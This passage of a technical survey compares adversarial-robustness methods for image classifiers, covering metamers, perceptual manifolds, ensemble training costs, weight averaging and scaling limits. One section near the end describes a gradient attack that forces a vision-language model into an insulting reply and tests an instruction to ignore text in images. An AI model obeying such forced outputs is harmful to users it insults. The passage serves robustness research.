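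Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues showed in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2023) how much the choice of regulariser can affect a model's measured alignment with human perception. They altered noise until its representation in the model matched that of a target image. They did this without a regulariser, with one that favours smooth images, and with an "adversarial" one that pushes the result away from the target's appearance. They then counted how often the result was closer to the target than to the starting noise, using LPIPS, the network-based measure of visual similarity that Srinivas and colleagues also used.

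| Network and images | No regulariser | Favours smooth images | Pushes away from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.00% | 21.09% | 1.33% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 63.25% | 79.00% | 0.33% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.25% | 41.41% | 1.00% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, ordinary | 0.00% | 16.25% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, adversarially trained | 51.00% | 45.75% | 14.00% |

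The smoothing regulariser usually increased networks' agreement with people, and it narrowed the gap between the adversarially trained VGG16 and ResNet-18 from 63 percentage points to about 38. Those two networks had similar robust accuracy (48.36% and 50.92%), so the 63-point gap without a regulariser supports Feather and colleagues' finding that robustness alone does not determine agreement with people.

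The adversarial regulariser brought nearly every score close to zero. This is partly expected, because the regulariser increases the LPIPS distance from the target, and LPIPS is also used to compute the score. But the result still shows that images that look quite different from a photograph can match the photograph's representation, even in a robust network, so a recognisable reconstruction is only one of many possible reconstructions.

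Nanda and colleagues also asked people to judge the images made without a regulariser. People matched images from the adversarially trained ResNet-50 to the target rather than the noise 99.5% of the time, compared with 5.33% for images from the ordinary one. These scores look better than Feather and colleagues' results because the task was easier. A picture can look more like a photograph of a dog than like random noise without being recognisable as a dog.

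### Counterfactual explanations

To find a counterfactual explanation, which alters an image $x^\star$ until a classifier $f$ gives a desired answer $y'$, researchers commonly minimise

$$r(x^\star, x) + \lambda\,\ell(f(x), y')$$

where $r$ measures the distance from the original and $\ell$ is the classification loss. An adversarial example solves the same problem, so the choice of $r$ largely decides whether the result is an informative picture or an invisible perturbation.

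Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, posted in January 2026, measured distance with the features of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, in order to explain ordinary classifiers. They first used an image generator to make a series of pictures leading from the original to some real example of the desired class. If $g(z_i)$ is the $i$-th picture and $h_k$ is the $k$-th layer of the robust network, they adjusted the series to minimise a weighted sum of

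$$\big\|h_k(g(z_{i+1})) - h_k(g(z_i))\big\|_2^2$$

over all layers and steps, so that the robust features changed as smoothly as possible. They then moved the end of the series back towards the original, for as long as the classifier still gave the desired answer.

On photographs of animals, Zaher and colleagues' pictures had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 8.3, where lower is better, compared with 12.7 for the best of four earlier methods. Computing the distance with a robust network instead of the usual one widened the gap to 9.1 against 28.3. They did not ask people to judge the pictures. Some of their measures also favour a method built on robust features, although they used a separate robust network to compute several of the distances.

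A more realistic picture does not necessarily show more accurately what the classifier uses. The generator and the robust features keep the picture natural whatever the classifier relies on, much as a smoothing regulariser does. If an ordinary classifier distinguishes cats from dogs partly by patterns people cannot see, this method will still show changes to the ears and muzzle. It is useful to know that these changes alter the classifier's answer, but the classifier may be far more sensitive to changes that the method is designed to leave out.

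### All the inputs a network accepts

Metamers sample the images that match one photograph. Salvatore and colleagues looked at everything that a network confidently assigns to a class. They define the network's perceptual manifold for class $c$ as

$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

where $D$ is the number of pixel values. To sample it, they start from uniform random noise, follow the gradient that raises the log-probability of the class, return any pixel value that leaves the range from 0 to 1, and stop as soon as the probability passes 0.9.

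They estimated the dimension of the resulting cloud of images in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the cloud along its principal directions:

$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the images vary equally in 10 directions and not at all in the rest, $d$ is 10. The other estimate compares each image's distances to its two nearest neighbours. It gives only a lower bound for high-dimensional sets, because a reliable estimate would need an impossibly large sample.

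| CIFAR-10 images, per class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images | about 10 | about 20 |
| Accepted by an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Accepted by the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

An image has 3,072 values, so the ordinary network's set extends in almost every direction. Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch with people exponential because volume generally grows exponentially with dimension. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 of a possible 150,528 for an ordinary ResNet-50, compared with about 20 for natural images.

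They found much the same for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and replacing the caption with gibberish did not change the result. This comparison is less informative than it sounds, because they required a similarity score of 0.6 between image and caption, while natural photographs typically reach about 0.3 with simple captions. The sampled set therefore leaves out most real pictures of the thing described.

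Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have sets of lower dimension. But the sets still differed from natural images in other respects. Salvatore and colleagues found that the main directions of variation in ordinary networks' sets overlapped with those in natural images only at chance level, and the most robust networks' sets overlapped only slightly more. The mix of coarse and fine detail in robust networks' samples was closer to that of natural images but did not match it.

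Most samples looked like noise, even from fairly robust networks. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy produced no recognisable pictures for any class, and its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016. The recognisable samples came from the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks. A network with 60.04% robust accuracy produced recognisable dogs (participation ratio 307) and horses (289). One with 71.07% produced recognisable horses (140), dogs (133) and deer (80).

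The fixed threshold of 0.9 complicates the comparison between networks. Ordinary networks are often more than 95% confident about test images, but robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident about those they classify correctly. For a robust network, the set excludes many real photographs and contains inputs that the network classifies with more confidence. Robust networks' lower confidence could account for some of the fall in dimension.

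### How readable gradients and unreadable inputs fit together

The gradient of a robust network at a photograph of a dog shows a dog, yet most images the same network confidently classifies as "dog" look like static. The two-pixel pictures show how both can be true. After robust training, the classifier's score is $x_1$, so its gradient is $(1, 0)$, the ideal one. Ignoring $x_2$ keeps the gradient clean, but it also makes the set of accepted pictures large, because the classifier accepts any value of $x_2$ even though $x_2$ is always 0 in real pictures.

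Compare this with a classifier whose score is

$$f(x) = \frac{x_1}{1 + x_2^2}$$

The second classifier's gradient is also $(1, 0)$ on every picture in the collection, and the distance from $(1, 0)$ to the decision boundary is 1 for both classifiers. At $(1, 3)$, a picture unlike any in the collection, the first classifier's score is still 1 but the second's has dropped to 0.1, so the second is less confident there. We can't tell the two classifiers apart from their gradients at natural images, because they differ only far from the data.

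Real networks seem to lie between these extremes. Robust training shapes how they respond near photographs and, to a lesser extent, makes them less confident elsewhere. What a search finds therefore depends heavily on where it starts. Gaziv and colleagues mostly started from photographs and reached recognisable animals, whereas Feather and colleagues and Salvatore and colleagues started from noise and often ended with noise. Where the search stops probably matters too. When Gaziv and colleagues started from noise, participants still chose the intended category 70% of the time, although the pictures of some categories were unconvincing. Their attack kept raising the class score up to a distance of 30, while Salvatore and colleagues stopped at the first image to pass 0.9.

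The two-pixel example also bears on Salvatore and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples. They argue that a set with more dimensions fills more of pixel space, so every image is closer to it. In support, they calculated the expected squared distance from a random image to a randomly placed ellipsoid of dimension $d$ and effective radius $R$:

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\Big\}^2$$

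The mean squared difference between two random images is 1/6 per pixel value, and the ellipsoid cannot reduce that difference in the $D-d$ directions where it has no width. In measurements on real networks, the distances to the accepted set from both random noise and natural images did grow as the dimension fell.

They conclude that networks cannot become robust until the dimension of these sets falls to human levels. The classifier with score $x_1$ is a counterexample to this as a general rule, because it accepts pictures with any value of $x_2$ but is as robust as the classifier that does not. Their formula also implies that the remaining gap in dimension has little effect on distance. With $D = 3{,}072$ and a radius large enough to remove the second term, reducing the dimension from 250 to 10 raises the expected squared distance only from about 470 to 510. Moreover, an attacker only needs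 to make a wrong class score highest, which can take a much smaller change than reaching 90% confidence. The correlation across 18 networks is good evidence that robustness and dimension are related in practice, but it does not establish that high dimension keeps today's robust networks vulnerable.

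## What training several models costs and how much robustness it adds

Adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training, and training an ensemble of such networks multiplies that again. A perturbation that has to fool several networks at once should be harder to find. Experiments on CIFAR-10 show that it is, but adding the second network gives most of the benefit.

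### Counting passes through a network

An ordinary training update takes one forward pass through the network, which computes the prediction, and one backward pass. Training against PGD with $K$ steps takes $K+1$ such pairs per update, one for each step of the attack and one to update the weights. Seven-step training therefore takes about 8 times as much computation as ordinary training, and training eight networks this way takes about 64 times as much as training one network ordinarily.

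This rule somewhat overstates the cost, because backward passes differ. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, count a full backward pass as two forward passes. During an attack the weights stay fixed, so the backward pass only has to compute the gradient for the image, which costs about one forward pass. An ordinary update then costs 3 forward passes and each attack step costs 2, so adversarial training costs

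$$\frac{2K+3}{3}$$

times as much as ordinary training.

| Networks, each with seven-step training | Cost by the $K+1$ rule | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 times ordinary | 5.7 times ordinary |
| 2 | 16 times | 11 times |
| 8 | 64 times | 45 times |
| 16 | 128 times | 91 times |

Bartoldson and colleagues train with ten attack steps and the TRADES loss. Each update takes 27 forward passes: 20 for the attack, 1 for the network's output on the unaltered image, and 6 for the loss and the weight update. That is nine times the compute of ordinary training, while the simple rule gives eleven.

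An adversarially trained network needs no more computation or memory to run than an ordinary one, but an ensemble of eight networks needs eight forward passes per image and eight times the memory for its weights.

### Two networks trained together

Grefenstette and colleagues asked how best to use a doubled budget. They trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with a mix of unaltered images and images from a seven-step attack, then attacked each model with 500 steps of PGD at a bound of 8/255.

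| Model | Accuracy after 500 steps |
|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 4% |
| Two ordinary networks | 2% |
| One adversarially trained network | 44% |
| One adversarially trained network of double size | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained separately | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained jointly | 52% |

Averaging two ordinary networks gave no protection. Later work likewise found that Bayesian ensembles without adversarial training are no more robust than a single network. Doubling the size of a robust network gained three points, as did adding a second, separately trained one. Training the networks jointly gained eight points for about the same amount of computation.

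When two networks train separately, each learns to resist perturbations made against itself. At test time, the attacker looks for a perturbation that fools their average prediction, and neither network has trained on perturbations of that kind. In joint training, every attack step follows the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss, and the weight updates reduce that same loss.

The joint loss also changes what each network has to learn, because it scales each network's correction by that network's share of the total probability for the correct class. The same shares weight the networks' input gradients.

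Suppose one network gives the correct class of an attacked picture a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. The weaker network receives only a tenth of the correction it would get if it were trained alone. It can therefore stay bad at pictures that the other network classifies well, and specialise in others.

The members of a jointly trained ensemble of four were poor classifiers by themselves. Their accuracy on unaltered images ranged from 49.0% to 79.1%, while the ensemble's was 87.6%. Under the strongest attack that Grefenstette and colleagues tried, the members scored between 23.7% and 43.9% and the ensemble scored 49.7%. They suggest that each member is more confident on the images it classifies robustly, and so counts for more in the average on those images, but they did not test this. Because the members do poorly alone, dropping some of them later is not a way to save money.

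Going from two jointly trained networks to four doubled the computation again but added almost no robustness. Under 20-step PGD, accuracy averaged over the last ten evaluations rose from 52% to 53%, and accuracy at the best point in training was 52% for both. The 49.7% comes from a stronger attack that Grefenstette and colleagues did not run on the pair, so the pair's 52% may also be slightly too high.

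### What each further network adds

Saligrama and Leclerc (2020), in *Revisiting Ensembles in an Adversarial Context*, tested ensembles of up to 16 ResNet-18s. They adversarially trained each network separately on CIFAR-10 from a different random start, with an L2 bound of 0.5, and averaged the networks' predictions.

| Networks | Accuracy, unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Gain per added network |
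|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.30% | 68.73% | |
| 2 | 88.92% | 71.19% | 2.46 points |
| 4 | 89.07% | 72.53% | 0.67 points |
| 8 | 89.36% | 73.08% | 0.14 points |
| 12 | 89.28% | 73.34% | 0.07 points |
| 16 | 89.18% | 73.37% | 0.01 points |

The second network adds more than half of the total 4.64-point gain. The last four together add 0.03 points, which would be three of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set.

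A simple formula describes these figures well. If $M$ is the number of networks, robust accuracy is close to

$$68.73 + 4.92\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)$$

Fitted only to the first two rows, it predicts 72.42%, 73.04%, 73.24% and 73.34% for the other four, each within 0.11 percentage points of the measured value. As the number of networks grows, the prediction levels off at about 73.7%. Averaging gradients shrinks partly correlated noise in the same way. The match is only suggestive, because accuracy differs from noise, but it is consistent with separately trained robust networks sharing most of their weaknesses.

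Saligrama and Leclerc explain the gain with an argument from game theory. The defender chooses how much weight to give each network, and the attacker then has to find one perturbation that works against the whole mixture. The best mixture cannot do worse than the best single network, because the defender could always put all the weight on that network. This guarantee does not extend to equal weights. Their more informative point is that two networks may make the same mistake on a picture but need different perturbations to make it.

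These robust accuracies all come from an attack of only seven steps, and Saligrama and Leclerc left tests with other attacks to future work. In Grefenstette and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of a pair of ordinary networks fell from 52% after five steps of PGD to 38% after 20 and 2% after 500. Adversarially trained models lost far less between five steps and 500, with the single network falling from 46% to 44% and the jointly trained pair from 56% to 52%. The pair's advantage over the single network shrank from ten points to eight, and a longer attack might similarly reduce the gains in Saligrama and Leclerc's table.

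### Using an ensemble to recover accuracy

Adversarial training reduces accuracy on unaltered images, and an ensemble can also recover some of that loss. Training at a smaller bound makes a network more accurate on these images but less robust, and averaging several such networks may make up for the lost robustness. Saligrama and Leclerc trained eight networks at an L2 bound of 0.22 and tested them at 0.5.

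| Model | Accuracy, unaltered images | Robust accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 94.6% | 0.4% |
| One network trained at 0.5 | 88.3% | 68.7% |
| Eight networks trained at 0.22 | 94.0% | 68.8% |

The ensemble matched the single network's robustness and recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the robust networks on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. At this L2 bound on CIFAR-10, the robust networks were on average 3.5 points less accurate on unaltered images. At 8/255 the gap was 7.6 points, and on CIFAR-100 it was 17.5.

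The 68.8% figure is less reliable than the others because networks trained at 0.22 are closer to ordinary networks than those trained at 0.5, and weak attacks overestimate robustness most for ordinary ensembles. A test with AutoAttack could show that the ensemble had lost some robustness.

Saligrama and Leclerc also tried a design that needs less computation, which joins layers from a strongly and a weakly robust network. One composite classified 91.4% of unaltered images correctly and 68.0% of attacked images. Averaging two composites raised these figures to 91.6% and 70.0%.

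### Training the members to differ or to cooperate

If separately trained networks share their weaknesses, it seems natural to train them to be different. Several methods do this during ensemble adversarial training. One encourages the networks to differ in their predictions for the wrong classes, another makes their input gradients less alike, and a third tries to give each network different non-robust features.

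Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, compared six of these methods with their own, which encourages cooperation instead. Each ensemble had three small networks (ResNet-20s). On CIFAR-10 with a bound of 0.031 (about 8/255), the six methods scored between 34.70% and 47.71% under AutoAttack, while the cooperative method scored 51.75%.

The cooperative method starts from the idea of a vote among three networks. If networks $b$ and $c$ agree about a picture, network $a$ can do little to change the outcome, but if they disagree, $a$ decides it. So when training $a$, Li and colleagues give more weight to pictures on which the other two differ. They multiply part of the loss by

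$$e^{\mu\,|h_b(\tilde x)-h_c(\tilde x)|}$$

where $h_b(\tilde x)$ and $h_c(\tilde x)$ are the probabilities that the other two networks give the correct class of the attacked picture $\tilde x$, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the effect. The part of the loss in question penalises differences between a network's output on a picture and on its attacked version.

Their ablation suggests that cooperation matters little, and that attacking the ensemble's average prediction during training matters more than either cooperation or diversity. The plain version of their training already attacked the ensemble this way, as Grefenstette and colleagues did, although each network then reduced its own loss instead of the ensemble's. It scored 56.36% under 20-step PGD, while the best of the six diversity methods scored 51.44%. Penalising output differences raised the score to 59.74%, and weighting that penalty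 by disagreement raised it only to 60.48%.

Adding a fourth ResNet-20, or using three networks of different depths, gave about 53% accuracy under AutoAttack. Li and colleagues note that a fourth network considerably increases computation and training time, and that three has become a common choice.

Another risk of training models' gradients to point in different directions is that the average gradient becomes shorter, which can make weak attacks fail even though adversarial examples remain. Bayesian ensembles can have the same problem. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's self-ensemble uses only one network, but it also proved much less robust than it first seemed.

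### Single-step training and averaged weights

Using an attack with a single gradient step reduces the computation needed to adversarially train one network from 5.7 to about 1.7 times that of ordinary training. But the network can overfit to single-step attacks, as Mądry and colleagues observed. When this happens suddenly, partway through training, researchers call it catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded a run in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass over the training data. In a rerun with more frequent checkpoints, the collapse took 75 batches of images, and accuracy on unaltered images rose throughout.

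Pan also kept a running average of the network's weights, updated after every batch:

$$\bar w \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w + 0.0005\,w$$

When the current weights $w$ collapsed, a network using the averaged weights $\bar w$ kept its accuracy of 44% to 46% under attack. Moving from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by less than 7.5% but removed about three quarters of the robustness, so the loss provided almost no signal for reversing the collapse. To correct such a collapse, Pan's method checks robustness on held-out images after each pass and resets the weights to their average if robustness has dropped more than eight points below its best. The method also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

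The results below are for ResNet-18 or a close variant under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |
| Pan's single-step method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |

Pan's method took about one hour on CIFAR-10, compared with two for PGD. It matched or slightly beat PGD with averaged weights. It did not collapse in any of four CIFAR-10 runs, but Pan calculates that the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%. Without resets, the method also collapsed once, and the held-out images did not reveal it.

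The second row of the table is more relevant to ensembles. Averaging the weights along a single training run added six points on CIFAR-10. It needs one extra copy of the weights during training and nothing extra at prediction, because the result is still one network. Grefenstette and colleagues gained eight points by training two networks jointly, which doubled the computation for both training and prediction. They used different networks and attacks, so the two gains are not strictly comparable. Some of their eight points might also have disappeared if they had combined joint training with weight averaging.

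### Larger networks and synthetic images

The largest improvements since 2018 have come from more data and larger networks. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* reports that the best CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 rose from 44% to 71% over six years, and that the leading models are often very large ones from industrial laboratories.

Much of the extra data is synthetic. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers use diffusion models to generate millions more. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared vision transformers of the same design, trained for the same amount with and without synthetic images. The one trained only on real images had 56.85% accuracy under 40-step PGD, and the one trained on nine synthetic images for every real one had 73.77%. This gain of about 17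 points is far larger than that of any ensemble discussed here, but it requires first training the generator and producing the images.

A generator may produce images very similar to those in the test set. Pan warns that information about the test images can leak into training and favour some methods, and cites a study on whether synthetic data inflates RobustBench scores in this way.

Wu and colleagues also tried a larger network and longer training. This table shows training times calculated from the speeds they report, and accuracies under AutoAttack.

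| Network | Passes over the data | Relative training cost | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 1 | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 3 | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 3.3 | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 16 | 74.97% |

Wu and colleagues gained 3.7 points from 16 times the computation, while Saligrama and Leclerc gained 4.6 from 16 separately trained networks. These gains are similar in size but hard to compare, because Wu and colleagues started from a much stronger model and used a much stronger attack. Their larger network also needs only about 3.3 times as much computation to run as the smaller one, whereas an ensemble of 16 needs 16 times as much as one network.

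An L2 bound of 0.5 allows a more direct comparison of the two groups' results. Wu and colleagues' larger network was 97.00% accurate on unaltered images and 86.06% accurate under AutoAttack. Saligrama and Leclerc's ensemble of eight, trained at a smaller bound, was 94.0% accurate on unaltered images and 68.8% accurate under an attack of only seven steps. A single large network trained with synthetic data is clearly better on both measures, if the compute to train it is available.

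### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict what more computation would achieve. They trained over 200 networks of different sizes on synthetic CIFAR-10 images of varying quality, and fitted the loss with

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but $E$ stays. Worse synthetic images make $E$ larger.

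The formula showed that earlier researchers had used networks too large for the amount of data. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack. It beat the previous leader, which had 267 million weights and used about the same training computation. Halving a network from its most efficient size requires only about 10% more training, and the smaller network then needs less computation for every prediction, whereas an ensemble needs more.

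Their best network, trained on 500 million images, reached 73.71% and required more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. By their formula, one of Grefenstette and colleagues' networks would have needed less than $2.7\times10^{19}$, so the same amount of computation could have trained at least 37 of them. If the trend in Saligrama and Leclerc's results held, averaging 37 separately trained networks would add about five points to one network's 44%. The large network scored nearly 30 points more than that single network, though better training methods and synthetic images account for part of the difference.

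Even so, the fitted formula levels off at about 90% robust accuracy with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic data. Getting close to that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate at 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. The exact figure is unreliable because it extrapolates a billionfold beyond their largest run, but it suggests that scaling up current methods is not enough to reach 90%.

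They also found a reason for the ceiling. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 attacked test images that had defeated their best network. They judged 727 of these, about 7% of the whole test set, to be invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. If people correctly classified every image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Leaving out the invalid images raised the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The human test was very small, but it gives some support to Fort's objection that perturbations of 8/255 can change what people see in tiny pictures.

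### The leading results in 2025 and 2026

The best published figures for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 are only slightly higher than 73.71%. Wu and colleagues reached 74.97% after 10,000 passes over 50,000 images, if they count passes in the usual way. At the speed they report, that training would take about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256, a large cluster of Google's AI chips, and again use on the order of $10^{21}$ operations.

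Bunzel's July 2026 comparison lists MeanSparse's 75.28% as the highest AutoAttack result among RobustBench's models, above the 73.71% at the top of the leaderboard's April table. MeanSparse has the same design as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network but adds a step after training, so training it probably also took a little over $10^{21}$ operations in total.

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, reports 76.4% accuracy under attack after replacing the last layer of Bartoldson and colleagues' network. The new layer classifies an image by how close its features are to a typical example of each class. Only this layer needs training, which takes little compute, but accuracy on unaltered images falls from 93.7% to 91.9%. The typical examples depend partly on which other images the network is classifying at the same time, which makes the gradients unreliable. Wang acknowledges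 this problem and designed a special attack to deal with it, under which the original network scored 74.1%. The 2.3-point gain is plausible, but the 76.4% can't be fairly ranked against the leaderboard until others have attacked the model.

None of these leading models is an ensemble of separately trained networks. Two networks of this quality, trained jointly, might still do better than one. But each would take over $10^{21}$ operations to train, and the same compute could instead be used to train a larger network.

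### More computation at prediction time

An ensemble uses more computation on each prediction, and so does letting a model reason for longer before it answers. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, studied longer reasoning in models that answer questions about images. They asked each model to describe a picture, used a gradient attack to force a particular insulting reply, and tested whether an instruction to ignore any text in the picture helped against the attack.

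The instruction did not help a model with no adversarial training, and the attack succeeded within 300 steps. In a model with extensive adversarial training, the instruction raised the attacker's loss from 12.4 to 21.1, meaning the insulting reply became much less likely. In the other experiments too, extra computation helped mainly when the model was already robust. Ensembles follow the same pattern. Adding a second network gained three to eight points for an adversarially trained network and nothing for an ordinary one.

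### The price of a readable gradient

For someone who wants a readable gradient and does not need robustness, an adversarially trained network produces one with a single forward and backward pass. Menn and colleagues' average over 270 ordinary networks needs 2,700 perturbations per photograph, which at 50 steps each takes 135,000 forward and backward passes. Leaving out the noisy copies reduces this to 13,500 passes but makes the shapes fainter.

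The computation needed for training depends on which networks are already available. Training 270 ordinary networks from scratch would take about 47 times as much computation as training one network of the same size with a seven-step attack. But Menn and colleagues downloaded their networks, so they only had to compute the attacks. If a robust ImageNet classifier needs 90 passes over 1.2 million photographs, with 17 forward passes per photograph each time, training it takes about 1.8 billion forward passes. Averaging takes about 270,000 forward passes for each photograph it is used on. Averaging over downloaded networks therefore takes less computation than adversarial training for up to about 6,800 photographs, and more beyond that. Anyone who can download a robust classifier avoids the computation for training it too.

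The saving is little use to someone who wants to know what ordinary networks respond to, because adversarial training changes that.
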